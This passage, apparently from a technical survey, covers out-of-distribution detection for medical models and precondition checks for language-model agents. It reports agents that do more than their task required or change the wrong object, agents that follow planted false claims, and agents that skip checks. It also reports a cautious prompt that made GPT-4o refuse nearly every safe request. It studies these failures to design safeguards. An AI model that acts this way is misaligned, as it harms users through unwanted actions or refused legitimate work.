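Referral makes up for this only if patients go. In Liberia, 218 of 739 referred people (29.5%) attended the eye clinic. In Moga, 9 of 64 (14%) followed the advice, and the harvest was the most common reason for not going. The Moga referrals were for moderate or worse disease or for swelling at the macula, while the Liberian ones also covered unusable photographs and other eye problems. If the 28 Liberian diabetics without a gradable eye attended at the overall rate, about 20 of them did not have their eyes examined.

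## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A quality check that learns from labels can only learn the faults that someone labelled. Another kind of check needs no examples of bad inputs, because it compares each new input with the system's training data and rejects those that look too different. Inputs from a different source or population than the training data are called out-of-distribution. Examples include a slide from another manufacturer's scanner and a holiday photograph uploaded to a brain-scan classifier.

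Checking for inputs unlike the training data is an unreliable way to find inputs that a system can't handle. The check's score doesn't reliably distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and the system may handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on some familiar ones.

### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

A classifier computes one number for each class, the logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

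p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used the highest of these probabilities as the score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a highest probability of 0.94, while logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.67. A check that rejects scores below 0.8 would accept the first input and reject the second.

For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, the score distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. (AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing would give 50%.) The probabilities themselves were misleading, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Unfamiliar inputs that resembled the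 training data were much harder to detect. For a model that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC against blog text was 61%.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits and ignores their overall size. Logits of 8, 2 and 1 give the same highest probability (0.997) as logits of 4, −2 and −3. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, kept the size by using an energy score:

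E(x) = −T × log Σ_k exp(z_k / T).

With the constant T set to 1, the two inputs have energies of about −8 and −4. Training tends to lower the energy of the training data, so the higher energy suggests a less familiar input. In a real example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had highest probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, an energy threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 33% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 51% for the equivalent threshold on the highest probability.

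Researchers still use energy, with corrections. *TriScore* (2026) combines it with other signals and corrects for a bias in the logits, which are higher for some classes than others even on familiar inputs. If one class's logit averages 6 on familiar inputs and another's averages 3, a logit of 6 is typical for the first class but high for the second. The method subtracts each class's average before computing the energy.

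A different approach looks at features, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculated the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and one covariance matrix Σ for how the features vary around those averages. The score for a new input with features f(x) is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

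D(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the nearest class average is (0, 0). An input at (2, 0) scores 2²/4 = 1, and an input at (0, 2) scores 2²/0.25 = 16. Both inputs are 2 units from the average, but the second scores higher because it differs in a direction in which the training data vary little.

One test used CIFAR-10 images as the familiar inputs and images of house numbers as the unfamiliar ones. With the threshold again set to accept 95% of familiar images, the highest class probability detected 32% of the unfamiliar ones and the basic Mahalanobis score detected 55%. Combining distances from several layers of the network and slightly altering each input before scoring it raised the Mahalanobis score's detection rate to 96%. A later version, Mahalanobis++, first scales every feature vector to length one. According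 to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), this stops the score from depending on the size of the features. *MahaVar* (2026) adds to Mahalanobis++ a measure of how much an input's distances to the different classes vary.

Density models instead estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution. One type, the normalizing flow, learns a reversible function that turns each input x into a value z with a standard normal distribution. With a single number as input, the score is

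log p(x) = log p(z) + log |dz/dx|.

If the function is z = (x − 5)/2, an input of 6 becomes 0.5 and has a log density of about −1.7. An input of 11 becomes 3 and has a log density of about −6.1, so the check would reject 11 before 6. When the input contains many numbers, the last term becomes the log of the determinant of a matrix of derivatives. Each layer of a typical flow leaves some of the numbers unchanged and uses them to set how much to scale and shift the others. This makes the layer easy to reverse and the determinant easy to compute.

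Density models can fail badly on raw pixels. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) found that advanced models trained on CIFAR-10 could rate pictures of house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 images. Partly for this reason, *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* (Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues, 2025) applied a normalizing flow to the features of a trained medical model rather than to pixels.

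### Training on examples of unwanted inputs

All four scores can work without any examples of unfamiliar inputs. Outlier exposure, the method that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds a set of such examples to the training. For a classifier, it minimises

average of −log p_y(x) on training data + λ × average of H(U, p(x′)) on outliers.

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the right class y a low probability. H is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U and the classifier's probabilities, and it is lowest when all classes get equal probability. With four classes, H for an outlier is 1.39 if the probabilities are equal and 3.46 if one class gets 97% and the others get 1% each. Training therefore makes the classifier spread probability more evenly across classes on outliers, so the highest class probability becomes a better check for them.

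Before this training, a check on CIFAR-10 had to reject 34.9% of familiar images to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. The training reduced that to 9.5%. The outliers used in training came from a large collection of web images that did not overlap with the test sets, so the benefit carried over to new kinds of image. For example, a house-number classifier learned to flag emojis as unfamiliar.

The choice of outliers matters a great deal, though. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy versions of images as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that random natural images were not very informative as outliers for a dataset of manufactured goods, where the anomalies can be subtle. A retinal check trained with pictures of cars and dogs as outliers would presumably struggle to detect slightly blurred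 retinal photographs.

Liu and colleagues also used outliers to train the energy score directly, penalizing training images whose energy was too high and outliers whose energy was too low. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that, in the ideal case, this training makes the energy a rescaled probability that an input came from the training data rather than from the chosen outliers. The score is then equivalent to that of an ordinary two-class classifier, and how well it works on other kinds of input depends on how they resemble the training data and the outliers.

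### The case against these scores

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better formula can't fix the usual methods. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and these may not show that an input belongs to none of them. The paper supports each of the argument's three premises with experiments.

**A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar image.** Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, contain objects from several classes. Classifiers are less certain about these photographs, even though they come from the training distribution. Scores based on logits separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

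Unfamiliar images can also get confident answers. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks. Across 14 larger models and three sets of unfamiliar images, a threshold on the highest class probability that accepted 95% of ImageNet images also accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones. For a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted about 95% of unfamiliar pairs based on image captions, which is no better than chance.

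**Feature distance can miss unfamiliar inputs.** Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It was 95% accurate on its own classes, but it gave dogs almost the same features as cats because it had never needed to learn the difference. The Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from the training features, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, where 50% is chance.

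To see how much of the problem comes from the features, researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that saw labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even the oracle could not fully separate the two in the harder datasets. They treat its remaining error as irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a non-linear method might separate features that a linear one can't. Irrelevant features also made detection worse. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so developers can't choose them in advance without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

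**Larger models and outlier exposure do not remove the mismatch.** Even with features from the largest model tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle had an error of over 5% on the hardest set. Outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the natural images used as outliers. It also made the classifier more than 10% less accurate on altered or differently sourced images of its own classes, because it had trained the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of inputs.

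Adding a "none of these" class had similar limits. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these", detected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice. Ensembles and Bayesian methods have a different problem. They measure how uncertain a model is about its own parameters, and that uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulates, even though unfamiliar inputs keep arriving.

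The same paper extends the criticism to density models. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect density model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same score. But an input of 2 is about 7.4 times as likely under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while an input of −2 is only about 0.0025 times as likely. The right decision depends on this ratio, and the familiar data alone isn't enough to calculate it.

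### What defenders can answer

The best reply is that the scores may track unfamiliarity well enough to be useful, even though they measure something else. Hendrycks and Gimpel made roughly this case in 2016 when they warned against reading softmax probabilities as confidence but still found them useful for ranking inputs. Scale also helps. On the hardest image set in the experiments by Li and colleagues, a threshold on the highest logit let through 85% of unfamiliar images with a small network and 45% with the largest one. Letting through 45% is still far too many for a medical check, but it's a big improvement.

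Outlier training is easier to defend. The proof in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* implies that energy training does address which distribution an input came from, at least for the outliers in the training set. Li and colleagues accept that a class for "anything else" is the most natural fix if its examples represent what will arrive later, but they consider this unrealistic for self-driving cars, which keep encountering new things. A clinic's intake may be more predictable, since many of its unwanted files will show the wrong body part, come from the wrong kind of scan or be damaged.

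Some of the failures also matter less for an input check than for a test that only detects unfamiliar inputs. If a familiar photograph could belong to two classes, rejecting it may prevent a wrong answer. The sentence pairs from image captions come from a dataset with the same three possible answers as the training data, so accepting them may have been right. Accepting dogs as trucks is a failure for either purpose. I think the argument gives good reason not to trust these scores untested, but it doesn't show that they are useless where a builder can test them on realistic inputs.

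### Why rankings from natural images did not carry over

Li and colleagues suggest that a model should often cope with images from another hospital instead of flagging them. But in *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue that medical training data are often too scarce for a model to cope, so detecting a change of scanner can matter more. Their benchmark has 14 datasets, three tasks and three kinds of shift.

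| Task | Same labels, different appearance | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing cells in tissue slides | other scanners | other tumour types, some from dogs | cervical and breast cell samples |
| Instruments in gallbladder surgery | smoke from the surgery | other instruments, robotic surgery on pigs | bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI | a withheld scanner, another MRI setting | stroke, brain tumours, CT scans | heart and abdominal scans |

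They ran 24 methods, all of which work on a finished model without retraining it. These are AUROC values for some of them on the near shifts:

| Method | Tissue | Surgery | Brain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 |
| ViM (features and logits) | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 |
| Highest class probability | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
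| Energy | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 |

Methods based on probabilities or logits tend to do well on natural images, but here they did little better than chance. On the surgical videos, the energy score did worse than chance because it tended to rate unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones. The surgical classifier seems to have used "grasper" as a default answer for instruments that fit no other class. Its average confidence in that answer was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from robotic surgery.

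Gutbrod and colleagues leave the precise reasons open, but suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes. Their features may therefore form more compact groups, which would favour distance-based scores. Pixel brightness had a standard deviation of about 0.15 in the tissue and surgical images, compared with 0.23 in ImageNet.

The benchmark's creators qualify the winning score of 96.1. The all-layer method sets its weights using examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and its early layers respond to basic properties such as edges and colours. It separated one set of slides almost perfectly when the species, scanner and institution had all changed, but did much worse on a set from the original scanner and institution where only the cell type differed. Much of its success therefore seems to come from recognising differences in equipment and staining rather than unfamiliar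 disease.

### Newer medical results

Lotfi and colleagues built a benchmark around a model that grades brain tumours on MRI. Their flow had an overall AUROC of 84.6%, ahead of the Mahalanobis score (80.9%) and the highest class probability (46.6%). Even so, catching 95% of unfamiliar scans would have meant rejecting 68% of familiar ones. The results varied widely with the kind of shift:

| Shift | AUROC |
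|---|---|
| Abdomen or lower spine instead of brain | 100 |
| Movement artefacts or added noise | 100 |
| CT instead of MRI | 99.1 |
| Children with brain tumours | 80.5 |
| Reduced resolution | 61.6 |
| Patients in sub-Saharan Africa | 60.1 |
| Stroke instead of tumour | 59.0 |

The check perfectly identified scans of the wrong organ, an error a technician would notice at once. It performed close to chance on scans that had lost detail, so it could not replace a check of image quality. It also mostly failed to distinguish strokes from tumours, although the model has no correct answer to give for a stroke.

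*DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compares each new image directly with the training data. It trains a network to separate that image from the training images and counts the training rounds needed. An unfamiliar image is easier to separate, so it takes fewer rounds. The hospital and the model's developer exchange network parameters but not images, so the training data stays private.

On the tissue slides from OpenMIBOOD, this method averaged an AUROC of 69.0% for near shifts and 98.3% for far ones. It reached 83.9% for chest X-rays with pacemakers and 88.0% for skin photographs with rulers. It takes 40 seconds to 4 minutes per image, which would be slow for a check that must finish while the patient is still at the camera.

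### Unfamiliar is not the same as inadequate

A pacemaker makes an X-ray unfamiliar to a model that trained only on patients without devices. But the task in that experiment was to detect an enlarged heart, and the outline of the heart may still be clear enough. A benchmark gives a detector credit for flagging this X-ray, whereas a clinic would want an answer if the model can give a reliable one. Familiarity and adequacy can combine in four ways:

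| | Adequate | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | a clear scan from the usual scanner: proceed | a blurred photograph from the usual camera: retake it |
| Unfamiliar | a clear scan from a new scanner that the model can still read: proceed | a CT scan sent to an MRI model: ask for the right scan |

An unfamiliarity check can pass inputs that are unfit for the task and flag inputs that are fit. If blurred photographs are common in the training data, the check may pass another one because it is familiar. It may also flag excellent images from a new scanner because their contrast differs from that of the training images.

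Suppose a clinic takes 900 scans on its usual scanner, 45 of them inadequate, and 100 on a new scanner, 20 of them inadequate. A perfect detector of unfamiliar scans, with an AUROC of 100%, rejects all 100 scans from the new scanner and none of the others. It catches 20 of the 65 inadequate scans (31%), and 80 of the 100 scans it rejects are adequate.

How much a new scanner affects accuracy depends on the model. The pathology classifier that Thaeter and colleagues tested stayed fairly accurate on images from a new scanner by the same maker, but not on images from other makers' scanners. A builder can measure the effect by having experts label a sample of images from each new scanner and testing the model on them. If the model does well, the check should let that scanner's images through. If it does badly, retaking the scan on the same machine won't help, and the model needs retraining or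 a new threshold.

Whether an input is fit also depends on the task. In OpenMIBOOD, even the best methods had trouble detecting moderate smoke in surgical videos. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke was often in parts of the picture without instruments, so it hardly affected the features the model used to identify the instruments. Accepting those frames may be correct for that task, but the same smoke could hide the organs if the task were to recognise them.

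### A 99% result on an easy test

Gupta and Monga (2026), in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification*, describe a web application that sorts MRI scans into three types of tumour and "no tumour". Its input check has two stages. The first measures colour, by averaging the differences between an image's red, green and blue values, and rejects the image if the result is 20 or more. The second rejects an image if any of these conditions holds:

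- its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is above 80
- its highest class probability is below 0.80
- its entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, is above 1.0.

Gupta and Monga tested the check on 50 brain MRI scans and 50 other images, which were photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. It got 99 of the 100 right, and the colour stage alone got 97 right. MRI scans are grey and most photographs are not, so nearly all of the result comes from colour, which has little to do with whether a scan can support a diagnosis.

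The published rates are also inconsistent. The colour stage has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 6%, the second stage has 98% and 2%, and the combination has 100% and 2%. If "positive" means a rejected image, the combination can't have fewer false positives than the colour stage, because any image the colour stage rejects stays rejected. If it means an accepted scan, the combination can't accept 100% of scans when the second stage accepts only 98%.

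Even a perfect result on 50 outliers would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, and only for outliers of the same kind. Suppose a hospital's next 100 unsuitable uploads are 10 colour photographs and 90 grey MRI scans with too little detail. The colour stage would catch the 10 photographs and let all 90 scans through. The second stage would have to catch the scans, but its ability to do so is untested because the test included no damaged scans. Gupta and Monga acknowledge this gap and also list CT and ultrasound among the images a harder test should include.

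The second stage can also reject good scans. If a clear scan shows a tumour that is hard to assign to one of two types, the highest probability may fall below 0.80, and the check treats the scan as invalid. The test included only 50 genuine scans, too few to show how often this happens with difficult cases. A more informative test would include tumours that are hard to classify, poor scans from the usual machine and good scans from unfamiliar machines, with separate results for each group.

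## Checking the state of the environment before an agent acts

Unlike a photograph being checked for quality, an agent's environment can change between tool calls, and the agent sees only the parts it looks up. An input check for an agent therefore has to determine whether particular facts are true when the agent acts.

### Preconditions in classical planning

Classical planning is the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. It describes a state s as the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action a comes with a list of preconditions, pre(a), the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). The action is valid in s only if s contains every precondition:

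pre(a) ⊆ s.

Carrying out an action a removes the facts in del(a) from the state and then adds the facts in add(a). In VirtualHome, a simulated house that researchers use to test planners, the preconditions of "switch on" are that the object is off and the agent is close to it.

In the earlier flight example, cancelling the traveller's current flight requires a booking on it, and booking the next departure requires a free window seat. If the next departure has no such seat, the agent could cancel the current flight but then fail to book the new one. A classical planner works through the whole sequence before carrying out any of it, so it would find the problem while the traveller still had a flight.

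A check that considers only the next action would allow the cancellation, because that action's preconditions hold. The builder has to add a free seat on B to the preconditions for cancelling A, because without one the cancellation would work but would not be warranted.

### When the model has to work out the preconditions

Classical planning assumes that someone has listed every action's preconditions and that the planner knows the complete state. A language-model agent usually gets a short request and a set of tools, so it has to infer what each action requires and call tools to learn about the state. A precondition can therefore be true, false or, if the agent hasn't looked up the relevant fact, unknown.

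*NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reassess prepared actions as news arrives, separates preconditions into facts that need evidence, permissions that allow an action, and impediments that must be absent. It also records where each one came from. If a source loses its support, so do any conclusions or copies that came from it. For example, an agent's note that flight B has window seats is no more reliable than the seat map it came from.

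*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines when an agent knows enough to make a write, an action that changes the environment. The agent's context (the text available to the model) must show the relevant tools, values and constraints, and the write must not contradict them. An agent can fail to meet this standard because the information never entered its context or because it overlooked information that was there.

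### The check, step by step

1. List what the action assumes, including what later steps will need.
2. Read the state with calls that change nothing.
3. Judge whether each reading is current and comes from a source with authority over that fact.
4. Act if every assumption holds. If one fails, abstain and say which. If one is still unknown, read more or ask.
5. Read the state again to confirm the effect.

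For the flight request, the first three steps might produce this list:

| Assumption | Where to read it | Why the reading could be wrong | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller has a booking on A | booking record | the traveller changed it by phone | tell the user |
| B is the next departure | live timetable | a delay after the page loaded | name the new next flight and ask |
| B has a free window seat | the airline's seat map | a cached copy | keep A and offer an aisle seat or a later flight |
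| The user accepts the fee and the new fare | fare rules and the user's messages | the user agreed before seeing the price | state the price and ask |

Suppose the seat map won't load but, according to last week's marketing email, B has plenty of window seats. The email is relevant and may be right, but it is old, and the airline's booking system won't use it to decide whether to accept the booking. The agent therefore still doesn't know whether the third assumption holds, and it should not cancel.

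A success message may mean only that the server received the request, so after booking, the agent should look for the new seat in the booking record before telling the traveller that everything is done.

### When the state changes after the check

Even a correct reading can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Suppose flight B has one window seat left, and such seats sell at random, one an hour on average. If the agent books ten seconds after the reading, the chance that the seat has already sold is about 0.3%. If the agent spends ten minutes on other steps before booking, the chance is about 15%.

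Reading again just before acting shortens the gap but does not close it. There are better fixes when the tools allow them:

- The booking system can combine the check and the action in one call, which books the seat only if it is still free and otherwise returns an error.
- The agent can put a temporary hold on the seat before it cancels anything.
- The agent can book B first and cancel A afterwards. If the booking fails, the traveller still has a flight. This order may mean paying for two flights for a short time, so the agent may need to ask first.

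There is little direct evidence on how often such changes make agents fail. Actions in *NAQD Env* never execute, so the benchmark can't measure the gap. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes a closely related benchmark, Momento. Its agents work across several sessions and have to treat what they learned in earlier ones as something they may need to verify again.

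### A check in code or a check by the model

A builder can write a precondition check as ordinary code or ask a language model to judge. *Household Task Planning with Multi-Objects State and Relationship Using Large Language Models* (Aoyama, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested the second option in VirtualHome. The goals included turning on all the lights and putting all the plums in the fridge. The starting state varied, so the agent could not assume that every light was off.

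At each step, the simulator supplied the state of the relevant objects as text, and a model proposed an action. The model then got the action's listed preconditions and answered yes or no to whether the state met them. After a "no", it named the unmet preconditions and proposed a new action, which ran without a second check. These are the success rates with and without the check, using the version that split the planning prompt into several parts:

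| | With check | Without check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, changing objects' states (312 tasks) | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o, moving objects (103 tasks) | 81.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, changing objects' states | 75.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, moving objects | 40.8% | 43.7% |

With the check, GPT-4o completed two more of the moving tasks and GPT-4o mini completed three fewer. Reading the state at all seems to have mattered far more than the check. An earlier planner that used GPT-4o without any information about the house completed 3.2% of the first kind of task and none of the second, though it also differed in other ways.

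The check also did little to stop invalid actions. With GPT-4o, 11.7% of the moving tasks ended because the simulator could not execute an action, both with and without the check. The simulator stores the preconditions and the state as data, so a few lines of code could presumably have compared them more reliably than the model did.

Code works well for checking facts that have a definite place in the data, such as a seat count or a required field. The check runs every time, and a persuasive message can't stop it. But someone has to write the rule for each tool, and a person or a model has to judge whether "fine, sort it out" approves a $90 fee, because that is hard to determine in code.

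### Informed abstention

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) combines the two kinds of check in a framework called informed abstention. The agent pauses before a tool call, names the unmet condition, and chooses its next step based on which of three gaps it has found.

| Gap | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: a required detail is missing or ambiguous | "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" when two employees are called Sarah | ask for that detail |
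| Verification: the agent can't confirm the state | a restarted server that has not reported that it is running | make one limited check, then hand over to a person if the doubt remains |
| Authority: the action makes a commitment that the user has not approved | a $5,000 bonus payment | state the action and its consequences, and ask for approval |

In the flight request, a missing travel date would be a specification gap, a seat map that won't load would be a verification gap, and an unapproved fee would be an authority gap. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that written policy should specify which actions need approval, because a model can be wrong about which ones are sensitive.

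A wrapper around the agent's tools runs the checks. One part compares each call with the tool's required fields. Another polls the state, retrying up to five times at half-second intervals. Although the wrapper runs outside the agent, it still relies on a model for the hardest judgement, which is whether the user has approved the action. A separate GPT-4o model judges this from the conversation, without seeing the agent's reasoning or system prompt.

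The test had 144 scenarios about staff records and computer infrastructure. In the 120 hazardous scenarios, the agent should have stopped. In the 24 safe ones, the user had given everything needed, including approval. Seven models ran each scenario with no policy, with a prompt asking for caution, and with the wrapper. Each cell below gives the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped, then the share of safe ones it completed.

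| Model | No policy | Cautious prompt | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |

The cautious prompt made GPT-4o reject nearly every safe request (it completed 1 of 24), but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more of them with the prompt than without it. With the wrapper, all seven models stopped in 87.5% to 90.8% of hazardous scenarios and completed 75% to 91.7% of safe ones.

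The comparison favours the wrapper, though. The "no policy" prompt pushed agents to act, with instructions to proceed efficiently and not to delay. Agents with the wrapper also got an extra instruction to go ahead without asking again once the user had confirmed. That instruction addresses the fault that made GPT-4o reject safe requests, and nobody tested it without the wrapper. There were also few safe scenarios. The full set of 144 consists of 24 originals and five paraphrases of each, so the 24 safe scenarios probably represent only four different situations.

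The remaining failures are hard to interpret. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute them to agents that declined on their own before calling a tool, a refusal the wrapper could not register. If that is right, some of the recorded failures were harmless.

### Agents that never look

The simplest failure is for the agent to skip the check. Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed runs by a GPT-5-mini agent on each of two benchmarks. On AppWorld, a set of nine simulated apps such as email and shopping, in 11 runs the agent never obtained the information it needed, and in 10 it overlooked information already in its context. On ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text, it never obtained the information in 8 runs and overlooked it in 20. In one example, the user asked the agent to delete a payment card everywhere, but the agent deleted it from one app and never checked whether others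 stored it.

The remedy, also called ACCORD, places a check before every write. Code identifies the writes, for instance from the type of web request. A second model receives the proposed action, the history and the task, makes read-only calls if needed, and approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, the agent receives the conflicting evidence but not the second model's assessment, and proposes a new action.

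| GPT-5-mini on AppWorld | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| Agent revises its own actions | 60.1% | 40.1% |
| Prompts to explore and to inspect contents | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| Prompts plus the check before each write | 78.0% | 62.6% |

Revising actions without new evidence made the results slightly worse, partly because wrong assumptions led the revision step to reject actions. Reading more of the environment helped a lot, but most of that gain came from the prompts. On the harder tasks, the prompts added 18.4 percentage points and the separate check added only another 2.2. The check requires extra model runs for every write.

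The published procedure limits the number of rejections. Once the agent reaches the limit, its next action goes ahead even if the second model rejects it, which keeps a harmless task from getting stuck. A builder who copies the method should have the agent stop and ask instead if that action is an irreversible cancellation. The score counts only completed tasks, so it doesn't show how well the check handles a task that the agent should abandon. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), which rebuilt the method for comparison, notes that Jiang and colleagues released no code and left several design choices open.

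### Agents that trust stale or wrong evidence

An agent can also check its environment and believe a false claim it finds there. Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026) tested this in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* with a benchmark called EnvTrustBench. Each case contains a plausible but false claim, records that show the true state, and a way for the agent to find out which is right. In one case, the agent must decide whether to replace a service's login credential. According to a note, the credential has expired, but the status page and the approval records show that no replacement is due.

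The benchmark has 55 such cases from 11 scenarios. Sheng and colleagues ran each case five times on 14 combinations of a model and an agent program, for 3,850 runs. The agent followed the false claim to the wrong result in 3,206 of them (83.3%). The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 55.3% of its runs. That combination never failed in the scenario about a database migration and always failed in the one about choosing a billing record. The project's page, *Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale*, gives the same total but slightly different rates for many combinations.

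These rates come from a stress test, so they don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. Every case contains a trap, and the results of earlier cases guided the design of later ones. Sheng and colleagues expect agents to do the tasks correctly without the false claim, but they report no success rate for that condition. Some of the claims imitate those an attacker would make, a problem that a later section covers.

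One of the successes illustrates the third step of the procedure. Claude Code had to decide whether a database migration could go ahead. A downloaded helper script contained a statement that it was the latest handover, and running it would have recorded a decision to migrate immediately. In all five attempts, Claude Code read the script without running it, saw that it would overwrite the decision file, and checked the statement against the current authority records. It then recorded that only a trial run was allowed.

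Most agent programs leave the model to judge whether its information is fit to act on. Sheng and colleagues inspected the source code of four open programs (Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and OpenCode). All four can block a command or require approval for it, but none forces the agent to corroborate a claim before relying on it or routinely records how old information is. Builders can add some of these safeguards by attaching a source and a time to every tool result and having code reject outdated ones, such as a seat map more than 30 seconds old.

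### Agents that ignore what they have seen

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026), a study largely from the AI company Cohere, placed complete task solutions in agents' environments and recorded how often the agents saw a solution and how often they opened or used it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents saw the solution file in 79% to 81% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The model gpt-oss-120b saw that text in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%.

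To check whether the agents suspected a trap, the researchers had another model classify the agents' reasoning after each time they saw the command. The classifier found no cases of suspicion. Among the AppWorld runs where gpt-oss-120b saw the command but didn't use it, 78% contained no mention of the command, and in another 21% the model mentioned it and moved on.

More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's use of the solutions on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. With reasoning already high, a message asking the agent to reflect, sent when the solution first appeared, raised it to 53%. A deployed system can send such a message for a known precondition, but not for something nobody anticipated. If the seat map shows no window seats, code can show the model that fact or block the cancellation. Three attempts to fine-tune the behaviour into a model produced no improvement.

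The study concerns useful information, and an agent that ignores a ready-made solution can still do the task by itself, so these rates don't apply directly to agents that ignore warnings. The ALFWorld failures are more relevant, because in 20 of those 30 runs the agent's action contradicted something it had already observed.

### Agents that guess the target

Sometimes the environment is in order, but the instruction does not make clear which object the agent should change. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench to measure what agents do in this situation. It covers 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service. Each task has 32 versions of the instruction, with the same environment and correct action. The versions vary in how clearly they state the intent (four levels), how precisely they identify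 the target (four levels), and how far a mistake would spread (two levels). Five combinations of model and agent program carried out the resulting 2,208 instructions without asking anyone to confirm their actions.

When an agent acted, it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases, depending on the combination. As a share of all runs, including those in which the agent did not act, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%. An unclear target did the most damage:

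| | Target named exactly | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| Correct and within scope, when it acted | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Wrong or excessive action, share of all runs | about 23% | about 54% |

Agents became much less likely to be right but only slightly less likely to act. They also acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Under Chow's rule, if a mistake becomes ten times as harmful and the burden of asking stays the same, the acceptable chance of error falls to a tenth.

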